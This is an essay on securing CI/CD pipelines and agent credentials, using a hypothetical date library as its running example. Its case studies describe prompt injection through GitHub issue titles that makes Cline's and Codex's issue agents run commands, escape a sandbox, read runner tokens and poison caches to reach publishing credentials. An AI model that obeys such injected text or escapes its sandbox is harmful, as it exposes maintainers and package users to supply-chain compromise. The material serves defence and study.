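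The approval requirement does not apply to pull_request_target, where it would be more useful. Cloud Posse, a company that builds cloud infrastructure, had long required approval for pull request workflows, but its *Security Update* describes how a researcher, Aviv Donenfeld, found a weakness in a pull_request_target workflow that built previews of the company's documentation. Cloud Posse removed the workflow and remarks that it is easy to assume the approval rule covers this event too.

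Datadog Security Labs' *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) suggests that projects that must keep the event run the workflow only after someone with write access adds a particular label to the pull request. Datadog calls this "not foolproof". One weakness is that an outside contributor may be able to push another commit after the maintainer has read the change.

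TechRepublic reported that in August 2026 GitHub also began holding runs that look suspicious until a repository owner approves them. This can catch a malicious push from a trusted account, which approval rules based on origin would allow.

### How common excess permissions are

In the best recent measurement, Moazen and colleagues examined 500 workflows, containing 12,915 jobs, from the most popular repositories. They classed 46.3% of the jobs as overprivileged, meaning at least one step held a permission that only another step needed.

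That figure is a poor measure of maintainers' carelessness, because GitHub grants permissions to whole jobs. By this definition, nearly any job with several steps is overprivileged, and 5,986 of the 6,175 multi-step jobs were. Some of the excess permissions are also trivial, such as read access to public code. When the researchers ran 39 of the jobs, they found 38 overprivileged, but only 14 after excluding public read access. The serious form of the problem therefore seems to affect roughly a third of these jobs, though the sample was small and the researchers chose it from jobs they had already classed as overprivileged.

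Their paper also cites a 2022 study by Koishybayev and colleagues, which found that 99.8% of workflows had read and write access. That study predates the read-only default, so its figure can't be taken as the current rate.

Ma and colleagues measured neglect more directly by looking for fixes that maintainers had made on the default branch but never carried over to release branches. For excessive permissions, 81.7% of the release branches that had the workflow still lacked the fix. A job started by a push to one of those branches uses the old file and its permissions. The percentage is calculated over branches, however, and a few projects have thousands of them. Across all types of flaw, 29.6% of the 24,238 projects had at least one branch missing a fix.

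Moazen and colleagues propose a runner that keeps the real token away from the steps and forwards only the requests each step is allowed to make. In their tests, it removed write access from about 83% of the steps that had held it and slowed steps by 7.9% on average. It doesn't work on the machines GitHub supplies, so a project would have to run its own. A simpler remedy is to move the step that needs write access into a separate job, but then files have to be passed between the two jobs.

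### A policy for the date library

The maintainers could adopt this policy with features available in late 2026:

| Origin | Job | Job token | Secrets | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer, by push | Test | Read code | None | None |
| Maintainer, by manual start | Release | Read code | Publishing key, from main only | A second maintainer |
| Timer | Nightly build | Read code, request an identity token | None | None |
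| Forked contribution | Test | Read code | None | A maintainer, for a first contribution |
| Dependabot | Test | Read code | None | None |
| Copilot | Test | Read code | None | A maintainer |
| Stranger's issue | Issue agent | Change issues, call the model | None | None |

The test job has the same permissions in every row, even for the maintainers' own pushes, because running tests never requires more. The policy therefore doesn't depend on correctly identifying who proposed a change. This matters most when a coding agent runs on a maintainer's laptop, because its pushes are indistinguishable from the maintainer's on GitHub.

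The issue agent also gets the same permissions whether a stranger opens an issue or a maintainer starts the agent manually, because a stranger wrote the issue text in both cases. If the agent runs on Copilot, it needs no stored key, because a job token can now include permission to call Copilot's models. The policy would still not have protected issues 40 to 60, because the agent needs permission to change issues.

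To enforce the table, the maintainers set the repository's default token to read-only and declare the two exceptions in the workflow files. An event rule allows pushes, pull requests, new issues, schedules and manual starts, but not pull_request_target or comments. The maintainers store the publishing key in the "release" environment, which accepts only the main branch and requires a second maintainer's approval. An actor rule names the people who may start the release workflow. This rule shouldn't cover the whole repository, because strangers could then no longer start the tests or the issue agent.

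The second approval is the most demanding requirement, and a library with one maintainer can't meet it. The maintainer could approve her own releases, which would at least stop an agent that has her Git credentials but can't operate the website as her.

### The objection that origin is a poor proxy

A critic could say that these rules base permissions on the source of a change when they should depend on its content. An attacker who steals a member's account gets that member's permissions, while a stranger who sends a useful fix faces restrictions.

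The default permissions do not protect against stolen accounts, because a push from a member's account gets a member's authority. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* describes attackers who used a group of compromised GitHub accounts to open harmless-looking pull requests and then push a malicious script directly to default branches. The script ran through GitHub's automation and stole secrets, and the attackers quickly reverted their changes to hide them.

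Attackers often steal credentials from pipelines that give outside contributors too many permissions. In March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of Trivy, a security scanner. A StepSecurity analysis cited by Fiedler and Larson traces the compromise to a `pull_request_target` workflow exploited three weeks earlier. The Trivy compromise then exposed a credential that let attackers publish malicious releases of LiteLLM, a popular Python package for calling language models. Withholding secrets from outside contributors' pull requests could have stopped these attacks at the first step.

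Rules for outsiders also stop the attacks that take the least effort. Anyone can open a free account and send pull requests to thousands of projects, and AI has made this easier. Stealing a maintainer's account takes more work for each victim. Datadog Security Labs describe hackerbot-claw, an AI-powered campaign that looked for workflows that mishandled strangers' input. It ran its own code in more than half of the repositories it targeted.

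A read-only token restricts the volunteer less than the objection suggests. It limits what the leap-year fix can do before anyone has read the code, regardless of the fix's quality, and the tests run just as well. Once a maintainer merges the fix, it has the same standing as her own code. The restriction mainly affects jobs that need a secret, such as previewing a website or testing against a paid service. Outsiders have to wait for those until a maintainer has reviewed the change, and some projects will find that annoying enough to look for a way around it.

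The objection does hold against policies that check only a change's origin. One member's account should not be enough to publish a release, whether the member, an agent or a thief is using it. Under the date library's policy, a thief with one maintainer's password could still push bad code to main, where the other maintainers might miss it, but would need a second maintainer to publish it.

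## Credentials for agents acting on someone's behalf

A coding agent on a maintainer's laptop usually uses the maintainer's credential. It could instead have its own account or use a token that names both the agent and the maintainer. The choice affects what the agent can access and what an investigator can later learn from the logs.

### Borrowed, separate and combined credentials

Suppose Ana, a maintainer of the date library, asks an agent to fix a bug, and it uses her credential. Engineers call this impersonation, and it leaves only Ana's name in the logs. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, calls the result a gap in the audit trail and recommends that agents stop impersonating users.

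An agent can also run with only some of a person's rights. Harness (2026), a company that sells pipeline software, creates a token for each agent run that carries a subset of the rights of the person who started the run. The platform refuses to create a token with a right that the person lacks, and deletes the token when the run ends. Because the token identifies the person, Harness separately records which agent made each call to an outside service, in which run and with what result. The outside service doesn't have this record, so if the agent edits a ticket there, the service may credit the edit to whoever set up the connection months earlier.

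An agent with its own account is easy to recognise in the logs, and the maintainers can restrict or disable it without affecting Ana. But the account has the same permissions whoever is asking. An intern who can open only two of a company's repositories could learn what is in eight others by asking a shared agent that can open all ten, which would make the agent a confused deputy. The log would record the agent's actions but not the intern's request. *AI Identity* (2026) also warns that applying older login standards to agents can leave them relying on permanent keys with broad access. If such a key leaks, it stays usable for a long time.

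In delegation, an agent acts for a person, and the record keeps their identities separate. A token that names both lets the service check and log each one.

| Credential | What limits the agent | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own | Her permissions, or the part copied into the token | The person, as if she had acted herself |
| The agent's own | The account's permissions, whoever asks | The agent, but not who asked |
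| A token naming both | What both of them may do, if the service checks both | The agent and the person it acted for |

### GitLab's composite identity

GitLab calls its version of the combined token "composite identity". It introduced the feature in January 2025 for an integration with Amazon's coding agent (GitLab, 2025), and now uses it for most of its own agents that run on runners. Composite identity requires a paid licence.

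When someone turns on one of these agents for a project, GitLab creates a service account (an account for a program rather than a person) and adds it to the project with the Developer role. If Ana then starts the agent, GitLab issues a token that belongs to the service account but lists her user ID among its scopes, for example as `user:123`. Scopes define what a token's holder may use it for.

For every request made with the token, GitLab checks the service account and Ana separately, and refuses the request unless both have access. According to GitLab's *Composite identity*, the agent gets the more restrictive of their two roles. The agent therefore works as a Developer even if Ana has the higher Maintainer role, and is limited to reading the project if she is. The intern with access to two repositories would not be able to use the agent to reach the other eight.

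GitLab's *Composite Identity*, a guide for the company's developers, explains that when the agent's service account opens a merge request, the request names Ana as its author. By default, GitLab stops authors from approving their own merge requests. If the service account were the author, Ana could ask an agent for a change and then approve it herself, without anyone else having to look at it.

Git stores both an author and a committer for each commit. When the agent pushes commits from the command line, Ana is the committer and the service account is the author, which shows that an agent wrote the code. If a project bars committers from approving a merge request, that rule applies to Ana because she is named as committer. Since version 19.3, audit log entries give the service account's name followed by "on behalf of" and Ana's username.

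GitLab's audit trail has gaps. GitLab warns that a service account's membership of a project shows only that the agent could have read the project, not that it did. The log of individual requests covers only one of GitLab's two APIs and omits Git operations, such as copying a whole repository. An investigator would have to find those operations in the job's own log. GitLab also deletes agent session records after a retention period.

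Composite identity doesn't apply to GitLab's chat agent on the website or in code editors, so it doesn't solve the problem of the agent on the laptop. It also doesn't apply to scheduled agents, because no person starts them.

### The "act" claim

GitLab's token works only on GitLab. Tokens that pass between services usually follow OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program access to an account without sharing the password. An OAuth extension, token exchange (RFC 8693), adds a standard way to name both the person and the program.

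In Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the exchange works as follows. The agent sends the authorization server, which issues tokens, one token that represents Ana and another that represents itself. The server checks both and can return a new token that contains both identities. Decoded, with invented names, it might look like this:

```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.example.com",
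  "aud":   "https://code.example.com",
  "exp":   1796440500,
  "scope": "push_branch",
  "sub":   "ana",
  "act":   { "sub": "coding-agent" }
}
```

The first three lines give the server that issued the token, the service that should accept it and the time it expires, in seconds since the start of 1970. The scope allows the holder to push a branch. The subject, "sub", is Ana, whose rights the agent is using. In a GitHub job's identity token, the subject describes the job instead. The "act" claim, short for actor, identifies the agent. If the agent had sent only Ana's token, the resulting token would have had no "act" claim, and the agent would have been impersonating Ana.

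Ana's original token can also contain a "may_act" claim, which names a party that may act for her. The server can check this claim before making the exchange, to prevent an unknown program with a copy of her token from registering itself as her agent. If one agent hands work to another, nested "act" claims can record the earlier agents, but services must ignore those earlier names when deciding on access.

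The claim identifies the agent but doesn't limit what it may do. Jones and colleagues let the server decide whether to issue such a token. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that OAuth scopes restrict what a program may do for a user but don't define what the user herself may do. A service that checks only for the "push_branch" scope could therefore let the agent push to a repository that Ana isn't allowed to change.

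Services also differ in how they identify the agent. Many infer the agent's identity from the registration of the program that requested the token, which fails when one registration covers several agents. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format for the claim that identifies the agent, with a label that distinguishes an AI agent from a person or an ordinary service. The proposal is one person's draft rather than a standard, and it lets each organisation decide which agent may act for whom.

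### Effective permissions as an intersection

A service that does check both parties still lacks one piece of information, which is what Ana asked for. Adding it gives a simple rule:

effective permissions = person's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between sets, so the agent may take an action only if it appears in all three.

For example, a programmer can write to 40 repositories. In each, she can push a branch, open a pull request, merge changes and alter settings, for a total of 160 permissions. Her company allows its coding agent to push branches and open pull requests in 10 repositories. Three of those belong to another team, and she can't write to them. She asks the agent to fix a bug in one of the other seven.

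| Whose permissions | Repositories | Actions in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programmer's | 40 | 4 | 160 |
| The agent's | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| The programmer's ∩ the agent's | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| The programmer's ∩ the agent's ∩ the task's | 1 | 2 | 2 |

An agent that borrowed her credential would have 160 permissions. With only its own account, it would have 20, including six that she lacks. A token that names both would limit it to the 14 permissions they share, and restricting the token to the task would leave two. If the bug were in one of the other team's three repositories, they would share no permissions there, and the agent should report that it can't do the job instead of looking for another credential.

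Composite identity covers only the first two sets. According to GitLab's documentation, an agent can reach every project open to both the user and the service account, even projects where the user has never run that agent. In the example, that is all seven repositories. Harness's tokens do reflect the task, since whoever writes the pipeline lists the resources and actions the agent needs.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) tested what the task limit adds. Five small open models worked through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, and in each scenario the model read text containing an attacker's instruction. The experiment recorded the model's next request, then submitted it with a broad token and under three forms of task limit. With the broad token, harmful actions went through in 8.9% to 37.8% of valid decisions, depending on the model. No harmful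 actions went through under the task limits, which also never refused a request that the task allowed.

The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hagverdiyev wrote the permissions for each task and counted an action as harmful only if it fell outside them. Any working check would have scored close to zero. A smaller test partly avoids this circularity by using six tasks from AgentDojo, an existing benchmark with its own scoring. Under that scoring, attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad permissions and in none of 24 with task limits. The agents completed the user's task in five runs with broad permissions and six with task limits, so the limits didn't visibly reduce completion, though it was low even without them.

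The experiment shows that the limits left the models as easy to fool as before. In the main test, the models chose 2,054 actions outside their tasks, and the service blocked them.

A task's permissions can be only as narrow as the service allows. In an example from *Beyond OAuth* (2026), a user tells an agent with a $500 spending limit to pay $100, and the agent could pay $499 without exceeding the limit. The paper proposes that each service check the whole call, including the amount, against what the user's task implies. For the bug fix, the service would check the repository and branch as well as the permission to push.

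An intersection of permissions also limits each action separately, but two permissions that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may read documents and send email. The task may require both, but the agent could combine them to send a confidential document to an outsider. Preventing this requires a rule about sequences of actions, which a service can enforce only if it tracks what the agent has already done.

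### A broker that checks purpose, time and approval

A pipeline task's permissions can change from hour to hour. For example, a release job should be able to publish a version only after a maintainer approves it. Avirneni calls this intent-aware authorization and uses signed approvals to distinguish between two jobs with the same identity. The central component is a credential broker, a service that is authorized to obtain credentials and issues short-lived ones to jobs that meet its rules.

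If the date library published to AWS storage this way, a release would take these steps:

1. The release job proves which job it is with a signed workload identity, the equivalent for programs of a login.
2. It presents an approval that gives the approver, the reason and an expiry time.
3. The broker passes the identity, the approval, the requested action and the current time to a policy engine, which is a program that evaluates written rules.
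4. If every rule passes, the broker obtains an AWS credential that lasts 15 minutes and gives it to the job.

One of Avirneni's sample rules lets a deployment job write to production storage only with an approved justification and only between 02:00 and 05:00. Rules could also require an open incident or a change ticket that nobody has withdrawn.

The broker doesn't cancel credentials that it has already issued. If the release manager withdraws an approval, the broker refuses the next request, but the current credential works until it expires. A job that gets one at 04:59 can therefore keep publishing until 05:14, after the window has closed. For most projects this is acceptable because it avoids the need to build a system that recalls credentials.

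Avirneni's April 2025 paper reports no evaluation, and it compares the design with older access models only in a table of ratings, such as "limited" and "high", that he assigned. He accepts that the checks may slow jobs down, and he assumes in his threat model that the broker is sound. An attacker who took over the broker could issue credentials to any job, so a project that adopts the design replaces many scattered keys with one very valuable target. The idea is reasonable, but this paper alone is not enough reason to choose it over a simpler measure, such as a required second approver.

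### When a timer starts the agent

A timer has no permissions of its own, so when it starts an agent, the platform has to supply another set for the intersection in place of the permissions of a user who starts the agent directly.

GitLab can run agents on schedules from every 15 minutes to every month, using a dedicated service account whose role is the only limit on what the agent can do. The plan in GitLab's *Enable SAs to run system-triggered Duo flows without composite identity*, which prepared for scheduled runs, added some safeguards. The token contains no user ID, has a narrower scope and expires after an hour. Before each run, GitLab checks that the account is active, belongs to the project and is not one that serves the whole GitLab installation. It also records whether a person, a system event or a schedule caused the run, in a field that later code can't change. GitLab's *Surface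 service account role in flow trigger and catalog UI* added a warning for people setting up a schedule that such runs have no human oversight.

According to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*, pull requests from a scheduled agent count as the work of whoever created the schedule, and that person can't approve them. The agent can act in only one repository, with tools that the creator selects. Copilot automations are available only in private and internal repositories, so the date library, which is public, can't use them.

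When a schedule starts a run, GitLab records the service account as both author and committer of the commits. This is more accurate than GitHub's record, because nobody was present, but the rules that keep Ana from approving her own agent's work would apparently not stop her from approving the work of an agent she had scheduled. GitHub closes that loophole by crediting her with changes she may never have seen. A platform could keep the record accurate and still close the loophole by giving the agent its own account with narrow permissions, recording that a timer started the run, and separately naming the schedule's creator as someone who may not approve the result.

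If Ana requests a large update at 5 p.m. and the job waits in a queue until 2 a.m., her permissions should still apply. Under *Propagate and enforce an explicit executor*, a plan for AI features in the website software Drupal, the system stores a reference to her account with the queued job. Only work that belongs to no one may use a service account, and callers can't choose the service account to get around their own limits. If the stored account no longer exists or an administrator has blocked it, the job stops before the agent does anything. Ana's job would therefore fail if she left the project that evening, which is probably right.

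An agent can also ask an absent person for permission. South describes an OAuth-related method called CIBA, in which the agent sends a request to the identity provider, which then prompts the person on their phone while the agent does other work. This suits a rare and serious step, such as a release, but not a nightly job that needs an answer while everyone is asleep. South also warns that people who receive too many requests start approving them by reflex.

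A timer does have the advantage of starting the same task every time, so a maintainer can write the task's permissions once, by hand, and have someone review them. The nightly build needs permission only to read the code and store the result. Because the task is so narrowly defined, the fact that no person started it matters much less than it would for an agent that takes any request.

### When the declared purpose is false

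The task's permissions are appropriate only if the task is described accurately, and an agent, or an attacker who has misled it, may supply a false description. Avirneni's sample approval includes the reason "Emergency patch to fix SLA breach" (an SLA breach is a broken promise about a service's reliability). His sample rules check that an approval exists and hasn't expired, but they don't check the reason. The approver alone is responsible for checking that it is true, and if an agent wrote the request, the approver is judging the agent's account of its own work. The sample approval also doesn't identify a commit. Unless the rules require one, an approval for one version would cover any other version that the same job released before the approval expired.

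Some designs let the model choose which tools it may use for a task. *Intent, Not Just Permissions*, from Auth0, a company that sells login services, suggests asking the model before it starts which tools it needs. For "schedule a meeting with the design team", it should name only the tool that creates calendar events. The application saves this list, checks it before every call and deletes it when the task ends. A hostile instruction that the agent reads later can't add to the list, because the check happens outside the model. But an instruction hidden in the original request can influence the list itself, and Auth0 says that working out the intended permissions from a user's words is an unsolved problem. The sample code also checks only whether the agent has any current task that includes the tool, so an agent with two tasks under way could use the tools of one for the other.

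In all the proposed answers, an agent can't gain permission through its own statements. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes information that may influence a decision from a source with the authority to make it. An issue that reads "this is urgent, please publish" may be a good reason for the agent to request a release, but someone entitled to give permission must approve it. Drupal's plan similarly treats a caller's statement about who started a run as an untrusted label, which is useful for tracing but must never determine access. For the date library, the broker could read the purpose from a maintainer-approved ticket that the agent can't edit, and require the ticket to name the exact commit.

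If the agent needs more access than the original task allowed, it can ask a person to widen the task through a channel the agent doesn't control, such as the prompt on Ana's phone. The usefulness of her approval then depends on the prompt's wording. "Allow write access?" gives her very little information, but if the platform generates the prompt from the actual request and includes the repository and branch, she can check what she is approving.

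The intersection also limits what an agent can gain by lying about its task. In the company example, an agent that described its task as broadly as possible could raise its permissions from two to 14, but not to 160, because the checks on the programmer and on the agent's account don't depend on the description. This is a good reason to give the agent's own account few permissions even when every task has its own limits.

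None of these checks prevent harm that an agent can do within its task. An agent with a true and properly approved purpose could fix the bug and add a back door in the same commit, using only the two permissions the programmer meant it to have.

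## How low-trust runs reach high-trust ones

The date library's policy gives each job only the token and secrets it needs, but jobs share things that these permissions don't cover. One job may save files that another loads the next night, trigger a second workflow by finishing, or leave something behind on a machine that a later job will use. If an outsider controls the first job, any of these channels can carry the outsider's code into a job with more authority, even if the first job never exceeds its own permissions.

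### What a cache carries between jobs

Most programs depend on many outside packages, which are slow to download for every run, so a cache keeps the downloaded files between runs. A job saves a folder under a name called a key, which the workflow often computes from the operating system and the list of package versions. According to GitHub's caching guide, a later job that uses exactly the same key gets a copy of the saved files in its own folder.

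The key describes what should be in the folder but doesn't show who put the files there. If an attacker saves altered packages under the key that the nightly build will look up, the build loads and runs them. A maintainer who rereads the repository will find nothing wrong, because the attacker hasn't changed it.

GitHub separates caches by branch, so a job for an ordinary pull request can't save files where the default branch's jobs will look for them. But jobs on the default branch share one cache. In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan points out that any workflow on that branch could read and write the cache under any key, even if the workflow's file never mentioned caching. Workflows started by a new issue also run on the default branch, so until June 2026 a stranger could start a job that wrote to the same cache as the nightly build.

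Nobody can overwrite an existing cache entry, and deleting one takes a permission that few jobs have. But GitHub clears out old entries when a repository's cache is full, and since November 2025 it has done so immediately instead of once a day. Khan found that an attacker could exploit this clean-up to free a key and claim it within minutes.

Caches can also leak credentials. GitHub advises projects not to keep them in cached folders, because anyone who can read a repository can open a pull request whose job reads the main branch's cache.

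### Cline's issue agent

Cline, the AI coding tool, is an open-source project with millions of users. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude sorted new issues, much as the date library's agent does. Any GitHub user could trigger the workflow by opening an issue. The workflow put the issue's title directly into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages.

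According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the job's token could read the code and change issues but couldn't push commits. The only secret in the job was the model's API key. Judged by its token, the job was about as restricted as the date library's issue agent.

Khan noticed the workflow in late December and used a copy of the repository to test what a stranger could do with it. On every attempt, an instruction in an issue title led the agent to run outside code. That code could write to the default branch's cache. Cline's nightly release workflow restored its packages from the same cache at about 2 a.m. UTC. The release workflow held the credentials for publishing to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and to two marketplaces for code-editor extensions.

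Cline had protected its production releases better. The production workflow didn't use the cache, and a maintainer had to approve each release. But the nightly credentials could also publish production versions, so an attacker who had them could publish directly to the registry without approval.

Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He contacted a Cline developer on January 8 and the chief executive on January 18, then emailed the company again on February 7, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on February 9. Cline removed the workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

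The next day, an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had working npm and marketplace credentials for Cline. He passed this on to Cline, which answered on February 11 that it had replaced every publishing credential and that an audit had found no unauthorized releases. The audit was right, but the exposed npm token still worked because someone had deleted the wrong one. Cline had checked npm's page of tokens for the organisation, which showed none active, but that page didn't list the exposed token.

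At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The attacker had left the tool itself unchanged from the previous version but added one instruction, which installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, on the user's machine. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token. According to a report by the security company Socket, excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, the package was downloaded around 90,000 times a week. The attacker didn't publish anything through the editor marketplaces, where Cline had successfully replaced its credentials.

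The damage was small because the attacker chose something harmless to install, but they could have published anything with the token. Cline now confirms a revocation by testing the old credential instead of looking at a dashboard. That test would have caught this mistake on the first day.

### What is known about the attacker's route

Cline's account establishes that the agent's workflow was vulnerable, that an exposed npm token stayed active after February 9, and that an outsider used it to publish on February 17. Any explanation of how the outsider got the token is an inference.

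There is fairly good evidence that the cache was tampered with. Between January 31 and February 3, several of Cline's nightly runs failed in an unusual way that Khan recognised as a sign of a tampered cache. He called it "unclear" whether the attacker had come in through the issue agent, though he thought this the most obvious path. Cline's post-mortem explains what an attacker could have done with the agent and the cache, but does not trace the theft step by step.

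After describing the route from the issue agent to the nightly credentials, The Hacker News (2026) dropped the hedging of earlier accounts and wrote that "this is exactly what happened", while the AI Incident Database kept the word "reportedly". Willison (2026) wrote that the issue and nightly workflows stored packages under the same cache key. Khan and Cline describe a broader weakness, in which a job with access to the cache could choose any key.

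The inferred route is probably correct. It was open for seven weeks, the nightly failures are consistent with it, and a day after Khan published, somebody claimed to have the credentials. But different people may have tampered with the cache, written to Khan and published version 2.3.0.

This doubt makes it less clear which fix mattered most. If the attacker reached the nightly workflow another way, removing the agent would not have protected the token. A nightly token that couldn't publish production versions would have limited the damage either way.

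### GitHub's read-only cache rule

GitHub changed the default four months after the release. Under *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a job can read the default branch's cache but not write to it if someone who isn't a collaborator could have caused the event and the job runs on the default branch's code. New issues, comments and `pull_request_target` meet both conditions. If such a job tries to write to that cache, it logs a warning and continues. Jobs triggered by pushes, schedules and manual starts can still write to it, and those triggered by ordinary pull requests can still write to their own separate cache.

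This closes the route that Khan described, at least when a stranger opens the issue. But the rule depends on the event that starts the job, which doesn't reliably indicate whose text the agent will read. If a maintainer of the date library manually starts the issue agent on a stranger's old issue, or a timer starts it on the day's new issues, the job can still write to the shared cache.

GitHub has also introduced a setting called `cache-mode`, which limits cache access for a single workflow or job. The date library's maintainers should use it to stop the issue agent from writing to the cache, whatever event triggers the agent. The agent only adds labels and comments, so it doesn't need write access.

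Projects can also make the separation at the receiving end. Khan advises them not to load caches in any workflow that holds publishing credentials, since for a release "integrity is more important than saving a few minutes of build time". Cline has adopted this measure, which is more robust because it still works if maintainers misjudge which other jobs a stranger can influence. If slower builds are a problem, a project could keep the cache for compiling and testing, and do a clean build only when it publishes.

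### Credentials for nightly builds and releases

Under the registries' rules, the nightly credentials Cline stored as secrets could also publish its production releases, although a reader of the workflow files could easily have taken them for separate, less powerful keys. Both editor marketplaces tie a token to the publisher, not to one extension, and Cline published its nightly and production extensions under the same publisher. npm can restrict a token to one package, but Cline released its nightly and production command-line tools as versions of a single package. Using different names or GitHub environments for the two tokens would not have changed this, because the registry controls what a token can publish.

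Khan recommends a separate publishing account and package name for nightly builds. The date library's maintainers could register a second package, "dates-nightly", with a credential that works only there. Someone who stole that credential could still harm people who install nightly versions, but they are usually few and have chosen to use unfinished code. The maintainers would have a second package to look after, and testers would have to change the package name to switch back to the main one.

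A project can also stop storing publishing keys. InfoQ (2026) reports that GitHub considers removing long-lived credentials from a pipeline the most effective single step against their theft. Some registries, such as npm, support trusted publishing, in which they accept a job's signed identity token instead of a key. Cline switched to trusted publishing after the incident. A credential copied in early February from a job that used it would have expired long before February 17.

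Trusted publishing doesn't help if an outsider can take over the publishing job while it runs. StepSecurity's *Top CI/CD Security Incidents* describes a workflow that fetched a pull request's code and published it to npm whenever somebody posted a certain comment. An outsider opened two pull requests and posted the comment. Ten malicious versions came out within about 20 minutes, and the outsider needed no stored token, password or maintainer's account.

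To guard against this, npm offers staged publishing, which holds a new version until someone approves it and completes a second login step. The approval happens at the registry, so it applies to every upload, including one made from somewhere else with a valid credential. Cline's approval rule was in its production workflow on GitHub, so someone with a stolen token could publish without running that workflow.

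Projects often give their release credentials to a bot account, which makes that account a target. In July 2026, an attacker compromised four AsyncAPI npm packages that together had more than three million weekly downloads. Datadog Security Labs, in *Compromised AsyncAPI npm packages* (2026), assesses that the attacker used a flaw in the project's pipeline to get its release bot's credentials. As at Cline, the flaw was public before the malicious release, so replacing the credentials promptly matters as much as fixing the workflow.

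### Artifacts and follow-on workflows

An artifact is a file that a job saves for people or later jobs to download, such as a test report or a compiled package. A follow-on workflow starts when another workflow finishes, triggered by GitHub's `workflow_run` event. In a common setup, the tests for a stranger's pull request run with a read-only token and save a report. A follow-on workflow with a more powerful token then reads the report and posts the results as a comment.

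This design is sensible because the stranger's code never runs beside the powerful token. But that code may have written the report. The follow-on workflow uses the maintainers' file from the default branch, so it looks like an internal job on GitHub, and the workflow's author may have assumed the report was the project's own output.

The possible harm depends on what the follow-on workflow does with the artifact. If the workflow reads the number of the pull request to comment on from the artifact, a stranger can change the number and make the bot comment elsewhere, which is a nuisance. If the artifact contains a program and the workflow runs it, the stranger can take the follow-on workflow's token. A project can prevent this by treating the artifact strictly as data, which means checking its format, never running anything in it, and taking facts such as the pull request's number from GitHub's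 own record of the first run. A release job should compile the package itself from the reviewed commit rather than use one built by an earlier test run.

GitHub's recent changes cover part of this. The read-only cache rule applies to follow-on workflows that begin with a fork's pull request. Version 7 of the checkout step also refuses to fetch a fork's code in those workflows, as The Hacker News reported in *GitHub Updates actions/checkout to Block Common Pwn Request Attack Patterns* (2026). Neither change makes it safe to run an artifact.

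A job can also start a more powerful one without passing it a file. The elementary-data attacker did this by tagging a release. The release workflow accepted the tag because creating one requires write access, but the job that handled strangers' comments had that access. Trend Micro notes that the project's legitimate pipeline signed the malicious package, so it carried the same signature as a genuine release. Either a read-only token for the comment job or a required approval before each release would have prevented this.

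### Runners that outlive a job

Some projects run jobs on their own machines instead of GitHub's fresh virtual ones, to use special hardware or save money. If a machine keeps running between jobs, a hostile job can leave behind an altered compiler or a program running in the background. The next job might be a release with the publishing key, and it would use the altered compiler.

The remedy is to reset the machine after every job, or at least to run outsiders' code on separate machines from those that build releases. The permission-splitting runner that Moazen and colleagues proposed has to run on the project's own machines, so a project that adopts it to narrow its jobs' permissions also takes on this problem.

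Running each job on a fresh machine protects only later jobs. Upwind's *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* describes GitHub's runners as "ephemeral but privileged", meaning that hostile code can use whatever the current job holds for as long as the job lasts. This includes credentials that the workflow never gave to the step where the code runs, because the software that manages the job runs on the same machine and needs the job's tokens.

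### The Codex issue labeler

The repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a workflow in which Codex read new issues and suggested labels. As at Cline, any user could start the workflow, and the issue's text went into the prompt. But OpenAI had tried to isolate Codex from the rest of the machine by running it in a sandbox, which restricts a program's access to files, other programs and the network.

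In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026) of the security company Depi describe a route from an issue to the publishing pipeline for Codex's npm package, which has millions of downloads a month. Depi's software had flagged the workflow, but its customers assumed it was a false alarm. In the researchers' tests, an issue's text led Codex to run commands that escaped the sandbox. The workflow had kept the job's tokens away from the agent, but the runner's managing program still had them in memory, where the researchers read them. They planned to use the tokens to plant files in the cache of a more privileged build workflow, and from there reach a job that could publish through trusted publishing.

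Worty and Madder write that the flaw gave them control over the publishing pipeline. Antipov (2026) is more cautious in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* ("The Codex sandbox failed to hold the AI agent"), noting that Depi ran the commands and extracted the tokens in its own test environment and did not publish a malicious version. OpenAI's public workflow also used a read-only sandbox, while Depi tested its escape in a looser mode that lets the agent write to its working folder. GitHub's cache rule may have blocked a later step, depending on the workflow's exact permissions. The finding is good evidence that an agent's sandbox can fail to protect tokens on the same machine, but weaker evidence that a stranger could have released a malicious Codex.

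OpenAI corrected the configuration and replaced the agent with a plain call to a model that has no tools for running commands. It paid an initial reward of $1,000 and had not settled the final amount by mid-November. The replacement is a better repair than a stronger sandbox would have been, because choosing labels only requires reading a text and picking from a list, and access to a command line would only add risk. A hostile issue might still cause the model to choose the wrong label.

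Cline's sample workflow takes another approach. According to Cline's documentation, the agent starts only when someone with write access to the repository mentions it in a comment. The agent's job gets a read-only token, and a separate job posts the answer. The access check keeps strangers from starting the agent, but a maintainer can still point it at a stranger's text, so the read-only token is still necessary.

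### Whether the attacks needed an agent

Many workflows expose the same channels without any AI. On October 29, 2026, the security company Radware reported a coordinated campaign against public GitHub repositories. The attackers put commands into issues, pull requests and comments to try to extract data from the pipelines, and Radware found evidence that some of the commands had run. The same technique, command injection, worked against elementary-data. It doesn't require a language model because the flaw is in the maintainers' own workflow file, which lets text run as code.

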